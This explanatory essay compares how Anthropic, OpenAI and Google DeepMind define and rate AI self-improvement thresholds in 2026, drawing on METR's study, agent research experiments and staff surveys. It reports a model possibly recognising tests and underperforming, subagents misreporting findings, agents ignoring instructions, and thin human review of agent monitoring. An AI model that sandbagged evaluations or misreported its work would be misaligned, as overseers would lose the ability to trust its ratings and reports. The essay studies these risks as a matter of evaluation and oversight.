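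In March 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research, which NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* summarises. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and the second if it dramatically accelerated AI development, which Anthropic took to mean fitting two years of ordinary progress into one.

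The entry-level researcher threshold proved hard to test for. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their answers were useful evidence because they worked with the model every day, but the sample was small and they all worked for the company whose model they were judging.

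Later that month, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under earlier versions, Anthropic had to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0 replaced this automatic stop with more flexible responses. Anthropic would no longer halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The policy also separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

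In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safeguards, and a Risk Report every three to six months for outside experts to review. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews developers' safety documents in detail in his newsletter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he found little in the new policy that would bind the company, because Anthropic can change it at any time, and he recommends reading it as a plan of action. But he thinks the Risk Reports matter, and so does the requirement that senior executives and the board get a chance to veto big advances in capability.

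A model can now reach the AI research threshold by fully automating Anthropic's AI research or by making AI progress at the company twice as fast. The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the acceleration, so a forecast can be enough.

Anthropic measures progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares how fast its models' scores have risen in different periods. Suppose scores had been rising 10 points a year. If one model scores 5 points above the trend and its successors go back to gaining 10 points a year, there was one jump but the rate hasn't changed. If its successors gain 20 points a year, the rate has doubled. The doubling has to be sustained because a single strong model could fit either case. It also has to come from AI's contribution. Buying twice as many chips might raise the rate too, but that wouldn't be a sign of self-improvement.

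### Google DeepMind: acceleration and automation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The first version, from May 2024, set two for machine-learning research. A model would reach the lower level if it could significantly speed up a leading laboratory's work, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher level if it could automate the whole AI research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

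The September 2025 version defines the levels differently. The acceleration level applies once people have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

The condition about cost is sensible, because an automated researcher that cost ten times as much as a person would do little to speed up research. "Any team" is a very demanding standard, because a model that could replace nine teams out of ten would fall short, even though Google could use it to transform most of its research. The acceleration level no longer has a numerical example, so Google has to decide what counts as "substantially". That level also describes something that has already happened, so reaching it isn't much of a warning. In November 2025, Google reported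 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

### The same laboratory on three scales

| Developer | Threshold | What has to happen | Speed of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research scientist or by sustained fast progress | 5 times |
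| Anthropic, 2025 | Entry-level researcher | The model can do the whole job | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI research | The model fully automates AI research, or AI causes a sustained acceleration | 2 times |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Acceleration | Models have made AI progress substantially faster | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Automation | The model can replace any team working on AI, at a similar cost | Not stated |

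If AI made a laboratory's progress 1.9 times as fast as before, the laboratory would be just short of Anthropic's threshold, a twofold speed-up, and less than a quarter of the way from ordinary speed to OpenAI's, a fivefold speed-up. Google could reasonably decide either that its own threshold had been met or that it had not.

The developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while METR's study of Anthropic compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research during the baseline period, a later doubling in pace understates the total speedup.

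### OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but that only Astra reached High for self-improvement. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement.

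OpenAI calls Astra its "first externally released model" to meet the threshold. This leaves open whether an unreleased model got there earlier.

OpenAI lists five tests of self-improvement in the system card for the two models. It labels the first two "Initial Stage" and the other three "Secondary Stage".

| Test | What the model has to do | What makes a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Study the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | It identifies the cause of the failure |
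| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program, or kernel, for an OpenAI chip | The kernel runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch | The model reaches a set level of accuracy in less time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Give an already trained model further training on a specified task | The model improves within a fixed budget of time and compute |
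| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a machine-learning model from competition data | Its predictions on unseen examples rank well against reference solutions |

The debugging test most resembles a researcher's daily work, since most experiments fail and someone has to find out why. It uses OpenAI's own failures, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers online. KernelGen tests the kind of work AlphaEvolve did for Google, where a much faster kernel cut training time by only 1%.

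NanoGPT is in principle the most revealing of the five, because getting the same result in less training time is what a laboratory wants from research. But the speedup may disappear in a model thousands of times larger. Mowshowitz calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a "huge jump" and sees it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from barely helping with a task to helping a great deal. He also notes that some scores fell, and wishes OpenAI had been more curious about why.

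In all five tests, someone other than the model chooses the problem, and the result can be scored. The tests cover much of the coding and experimental work but not choosing the research question or approving the large training run, so a model could score highly on all five and still depend on people for those decisions.

OpenAI's definition of High, at least as worded in 2025, is about how much a model helps researchers, but the tests measure what the model can do alone. A model might write excellent kernels and still not speed up a laboratory's research much, if kernels weren't what was slowing it down. To measure the benefit more directly, OpenAI could give the model to randomly chosen research teams and compare their progress with that of the others. Mowshowitz considers the five tests inadequate by themselves but adequate when combined with what OpenAI's staff have learned from using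 the model. That seems reasonable, although outsiders can't inspect the staff's experience.

The line between Astra and Sol is less clear than their ratings suggest. The two models score very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, although they differ substantially on several other tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. For research that needs many attempts, five copies of Sol might well achieve more than one copy of Astra. OpenAI rates each model separately, but a laboratory's research also depends on how many copies it can afford to run.

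A High rating doesn't prevent a release. OpenAI sells Astra for science, legal work, slides and spreadsheets. The company says it expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened containment during internal training and evaluation. These measures address its main worry, that a research agent could corrupt the work behind later models. Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

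High is also far short of fully automated research, which OpenAI's scale places at Critical. A researcher who gets an excellent engineer as an assistant still chooses the project, interprets the results and decides what to build. In September, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Astra's rating is good evidence that AI has become a powerful assistant in AI research, and therefore of what Ball calls weak recursion, but it isn't evidence of strong recursion or compounding gains.

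### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's verdict changed within days in November 2026, after its estimates had been rising for some time.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate or verdict |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report: its models haven't reached the threshold |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 card: progress is at least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | Share-sale filing: no current model has crossed the threshold, but the company may soon reach it |
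| 5 November | METR's study: 1.9 times as fast |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 card: 1.88 times as fast, threshold not reached |
| 10 November | Amended filing: threshold met, because of expected progress |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also cites an estimate of about 1.7 from the card for Claude Haiku, a smaller model. On this evidence, Anthropic hadn't observed a sustained doubling when it released Opus 5.5. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* says the company was still evaluating data on 2 November.

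The Fable 5.2 card contained an important change. Anthropic had earlier explained the strong results of its Mythos models as a one-time jump. It now wrote that a "change of slope" fitted the scores better. In the earlier example, this is the difference between one model landing above the old line and every new model gaining more points a year. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.)

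Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 fits of the trend, the result was 2 or higher. Anthropic still concluded that internal use of the model wasn't doubling the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that the company had no basis for confidence in this, since it couldn't rule out a doubling. After reading her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

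The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, which weakens their argument. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this figure uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI by itself has made progress about 1.72 times as fast. At that share, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to have doubled it.

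Anthropic's "not yet" was probably right as a best guess about what it had observed, but it was a much weaker reason to rule out that the threshold had been reached. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR's 95% interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At 2.8, AI would account for a speed-up of about 2.4 times even if it contributed only 80% of the acceleration.

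The model was further from the other half of the threshold. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but wasn't certain. Anthropic had told METR that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each equivalent to about a month of unpublished academic work. It also completed nearly all of a long task of which earlier models had completed between half and three quarters.

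Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it hadn't observed the required acceleration from current models. The two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because the Fable 5.2 card assessed a single model, while the filing was about where the company was heading. But the policy had covered expected progress all along, so someone who read only the card would have misunderstood where Anthropic stood.

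The setting may have encouraged candour. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a price range for its shares in the same filing, and that the company and its existing shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion. Investors can sue if such a document omits a serious risk, whereas a voluntary safety policy gives the public far less to rely on.

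Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* says the decision reflects a reassessment of risk, not necessarily a recent technical discovery. The safeguards it lists include broader monitoring of the models, stronger computer security and more testing for weaknesses. Anthropic is also considering a policy change that would keep people in control of how it develops frontier models. It told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create the next generations without meaningful human oversight.

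### Companies that grade their own models

AI companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate self-improvement. Admitting that a threshold has been reached can oblige a company to spend money on safeguards, and may alarm the public. But investors may like the idea that its models are helping to build better ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it can't. So it's hard to tell in advance which way a company's rating will be biased. OpenAI gave Astra the less convenient rating, and Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting it.

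Outside checks help only as far as other people can follow them. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how Anthropic invited METR to examine its August claim that it hadn't reached the threshold. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR has independently checked the claim, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

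Thresholds can also change before a model reaches them. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found no public definition of the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require the fourth. But it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

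Some rewording improves the definitions. OpenAI was right to separate research ability from self-replication, and a company that discovers a bad test should replace it. The timing deserves more suspicion, because a new definition is easier to trust if the company announces it while its models are still far from meeting the old one. Anthropic deserves credit for keeping the idea of two years' progress in one year and eventually declaring that it had met that threshold.

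Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes seems to. Astra did slightly worse than the previous model on OpenAI's high-level biological tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra noticed some of the tests and held back, but the evaluators may have measured different skills. A developer that can't tell these explanations apart can't be confident in a low score.

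This makes a rating below High weaker evidence than a rating of High, because a model can hide an ability by doing badly on a test but can't solve a hard research problem by pretending. Reward hacking or leaked answers could still inflate a score, so OpenAI would also have to rule those out. Anthropic's doubling test has the same weakness, because the index is built from test scores.

The most serious problem in grading self-improvement is timing. A model can affect its successor as soon as the laboratory's own staff start using it, whereas a chemical or biological danger may grow when outsiders gain access. By the time the public sees a rating, the model may have been doing research for months. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Fable 5.2 is a variant of the second, and Anthropic had a more advanced model by the time it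 released Fable 5.2 in November. The early version that METR examined was also better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the released model to keep it below the threshold. He has no direct evidence for this, and developers often change a model before release for other reasons. Either way, the public rating applied to a model that was less capable at research than the ones Anthropic was already using internally.

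### Why the developers use these scales

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. The company says preparing tests and safeguards early will let it release the benefits of such capabilities safely. This is a reasonable argument for setting a threshold before anyone knows exactly how a danger will develop.

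Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would turn the idea into law. Mowshowitz accepts that this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own frameworks, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act wrote the general idea of a safety framework into law. But the policies didn't produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and government action remained slow.

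Anthropic's main defence of the flexibility in version 3.0 is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and the world might be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz replies that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. His objection is especially serious for any agreement to slow down, which would depend on each company trusting the others to keep their word even when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

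Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the secrecy on both safety and commercial grounds. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's research could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and has promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy. His argument justifies hiding the methods, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government auditor who could examine it in confidence.

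OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the voluntary frameworks may eventually have to become widely required safety standards, according to Kumari in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. He has suggested that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could help enforce them. For self-improvement, an auditor would need access to models before release and the authority to decide whether a threshold had been met. It would also need a common definition, because a laboratory whose progress has doubled can currently be above Anthropic's threshold but well below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

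## What evidence supports a low current level, and does it still hold?

In November 2026 OpenAI rated a released model High for self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI research. Neither company claims that its models build their successors alone, so the current level can still look "low". The case for that rating consists of four claims:

- People still choose what to research.
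- AI agents fail at open-ended research, in which no program can score the answer.
- Agents need frequent help with ordinary research tasks.
- AI hasn't clearly made overall progress faster.

The claim about overall progress concerns acceleration, and the others concern autonomy. None of them concerns the share of work that AI does, which would be hard to call low. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was below the researchers' working time until June, so the August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday was recent. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

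### Who chooses the research

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use agents, reports that people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produce by type of work, using Epoch AI's first attempt at a list of AI research tasks. The amount of text grew for every type of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. However, the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because an agent might write thousands of lines of code to run an experiment but need only one sentence to suggest it.

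Anthropic has tried to measure autonomy more directly with an automation index, which also relies on Epoch AI's work. Its scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with nobody involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. (Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

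IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouping them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore rating its own role in the work, and people could check its ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks.

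The jump may also overstate how much Claude improved. If a quarter of the tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised all of them to AL4 by August. But even if the true rise was smaller, people now supervise a good deal of work that they used to direct closely.

That supervision may not be very thorough. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Staff also see agents' work during their own projects, so this isn't the only human check. Still, people can direct the research agenda without knowing much about what the agents are doing.

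Agents have begun to compete with people on smaller decisions. According to the technology news site gentic.news, Anthropic looked at the next step that researchers chose during their work and assessed whether Claude would have chosen better. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude had an advantage because Anthropic picked difficult moments where the person's choice had left room for improvement. The comparison also covered only steps within a project, so it did not test whether Claude can judge which projects are worth starting.

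The most recent outside evidence supports the claim that people still make the big decisions. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat. But who makes those decisions depends on what people permit as well as on what AI can do. A laboratory that always kept the final say would stay "low" by this measure even if agents became better than its staff at choosing experiments.

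### Two research questions and six days

Researchers often test AI on open-ended work by submitting papers it has written to academic conferences, but peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many such papers and announce only the acceptances.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, then asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders knew the problem well from months of work on it.

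They did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for chips, and full access to the web. Each could delegate work to subagents and get feedback from several AI reviewers. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted after both agents submitted drafts their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject".

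The original authors rejected both final papers.

| | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Early exploration | Planned 42 hours, settled on a method after 5 | Ruled out six approaches within 14 hours |
| Model credit used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References, compared with the original paper | 16 against 52 | 36 against 69 |

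Both sets of authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on them when the results were weak. Because they began with the most ambitious idea, giving up in this way led them towards the least interesting one. In the tabular-data run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

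Feedback didn't help much. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the authors later criticized, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers no longer overclaimed but contributed little. They rarely used their subagents to start over. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

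The agents did manage all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators on the project had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of faked results. Subagents misreported findings five times, and the agent coordinating them noticed each time.

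Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether the scaffold or the model was to blame. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one properly. It did find a real dataset to work with, but its paper made no new contribution either.

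Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading work written by an AI. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. A more serious gap is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took much longer and used far more computing, so a good researcher in a hurry might also have fallen short of the NeurIPS standard. But lack of time can't explain why the Claude agents stopped with more than half their credit unspent.

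It's less clear how much the failure matters for recursive self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If laboratories can make most of their progress by raising scores, an agent that couldn't get a paper accepted at NeurIPS could still contribute a lot to building the next model.

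### Newer claims about open-ended work

Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.2 solves most of its month-long research tasks. If outsiders confirmed this, it would cast serious doubt on the claim that agents fail at open-ended research. But solving a task with a known goal is easier than deciding what would count as a good answer, which the agents in the shadow evaluations had to do.

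Anthropic had already reported high scores on work it called "open-ended". In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest such tasks, up 50 percentage points, according to gentic.news. Those tasks were coding sessions, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged whether Claude had succeeded. Opus 4.8 failed the shadow evaluations within months of that result, so "open-ended" must refer to very different kinds of work in the two cases.

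In a separate experiment on correcting misaligned behaviour, Anthropic compared an automated researcher with six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules. The people's methods closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score, while the automated researcher's closed 85%. This is a striking result on an important safety problem, but the problem is one that can be scored. The human figure also comes from the same benchmarks the methods were trained against, so the comparison doesn't show how well either side's methods would work elsewhere.

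The claim that agents fail at open-ended research was therefore well supported for mid-2026 models, and it remains the best outside evidence for a "low" rating. It is not yet clear whether the claim holds for the November models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### How much help agents need

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune says could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

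The same announcement contains the best evidence that agents need help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim about the intern, since "under human direction" allows any amount of help and OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate. But someone told that an intern could do a few days' work might expect it to need help less often on tasks that take a day or less.

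Naam found that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents finished without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they could do tasks of up to about 15 minutes alone with 80% reliability, and they did little better in July than over the whole period.

An 86% success rate can be too low for research, which requires many steps. If a project needs 20 steps, each with an independent 86% chance of success, and one failure ruins the project, it succeeds only about 5% of the time. Real agents have better chances than this because they can notice a mistake and try again. But the calculation shows why an agent that is useful for short tasks may be unable to run a project that takes weeks.

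Naam's figure may understate what agents can do. A researcher might interrupt an agent to save an hour or because she has changed her mind, when the agent might have finished the job if left alone. OpenAI also found that its researchers gave agents more complex tasks as the year went on, so the agents could have improved while their success rate stayed about the same. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

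OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July when it counted tasks done with and without help. So agents may have become better at working with people without becoming much more independent. Similarly, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR in the autumn that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The claim that agents need frequent help therefore still held in October, at least for tasks longer than a few hours.

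### Why tests make agents look more independent

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven automatically scored machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. This was good evidence that the level was low, because the agents were quick but made poor use of extra time.

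Agents have since overtaken experts on several longer tasks that have a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues cite demonstrations such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. In an internal Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of training code run 52 times as fast, compared with about four times for a skilled person working for four to eight hours, according to a summary by the agency Winsome Marketing. As with Google's faster kernel, though, making one program much faster may not speed up research much. The advantage people had on RE-Bench now seems to hold mainly for work that no program can score.

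METR's time horizons show the same improvement. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, meaning it could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Once a model can do nearly every task in a test, the few that remain can't distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. The time horizon is therefore strong evidence that models have improved enormously, but it can no longer show how fast they are improving.

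METR estimated a time horizon of about three hours for Mythos Preview at 80% reliability, 12 times Naam's figure of about 15 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI. Naam assumes that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, or 16 and 44 times the OpenAI figure. He concludes that real research is at least ten times as hard as the benchmarks suggest.

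As Naam admits, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the tasks differ and OpenAI's researchers can step in whenever they like. METR's test tasks come with clear instructions, whereas a researcher usually hands an agent part of an unfinished project and may forget to mention something important. The 15-minute horizon probably understates what agents can do, and the three-hour horizon overstates how long a researcher can leave them alone.

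### What staff say about their own speed

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

People often cited the trial as evidence that AI wasn't speeding anything up. Its 19% figure is a weak guide to late 2026 because the tools have changed so much, but its lesson about self-assessment is more durable. METR (2026) has collected newer data on how AI affects developers' speed, but a fair comparison was harder because some developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

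In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold in informal polls on the company's chat system, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

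METR had been just as critical of a staff survey that pointed the other way, which Anthropic's February risk report relied on partly to argue that the risk was low. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and said that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If the 12-fold estimate deserves little weight, so do surveys in which staff say that AI can't replace them.

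Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, the overall gain could be small. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at a third of the work and left the rest unchanged, they would finish all of it only 1.44 times as fast. Something like this has happened at Anthropic. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the real gain, according to the news site The Decoder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the new bottleneck because there was so much more code to check.

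### Whether progress has sped up

Until the autumn, it was reasonable to doubt that AI had sped up progress much. In August, Anthropic judged that AI was making its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

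METR then studied Anthropic through around fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. METR's estimate of a doubling was rough, and it wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

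The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results of METR's alternative analyses. The last column below assumes that AI caused 80% of the extra speed in every case, which was METR's rough guess for the acceleration as a whole.

| Analysis | Speed of progress, compared with before | Speed from AI's contribution alone |
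|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 1.08 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 1.32 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 1.72 times |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 times | 2.52 times |

In the lowest case, AI has hardly sped anything up. Including other developers' models reduces the estimate, and METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

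Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three. The cause seemed to be the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rather than AI taking over the research. Two separate straight lines predicted the data better than the other curves Epoch AI tried, including a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply, as capability might in an intelligence explosion. This suggests a single change of pace rather than a continuing acceleration.

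METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement about what remains. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking that judgement properly, but even people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

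Someone relying on public information could have missed the change. Mowshowitz points out that a one-time jump with Mythos remained a possible explanation until METR included data on unreleased models. It is therefore no longer safe to say that AI hasn't clearly sped up progress at Anthropic, at least on well-specified tasks. That may still be true of other laboratories, or of abilities that are harder to measure. A doubling also doesn't show that the gains sustain themselves, which depends on the strength of the loop.

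### Which kind of "low" survives

The evidence looks contradictory until one separates the share of work, autonomy and acceleration, and notes who did the measuring.

| Evidence from 2026 | What it measures | Who measured it | Result | Is the level low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Share of work | Anthropic | Over 80% by Claude | No |
| Agent-workdays | Share of work | OpenAI | 3.1 per human workday | No |
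| Automation index | Share of work at each level of autonomy | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater | 26% led by AI, none fully autonomous | Only for full autonomy |
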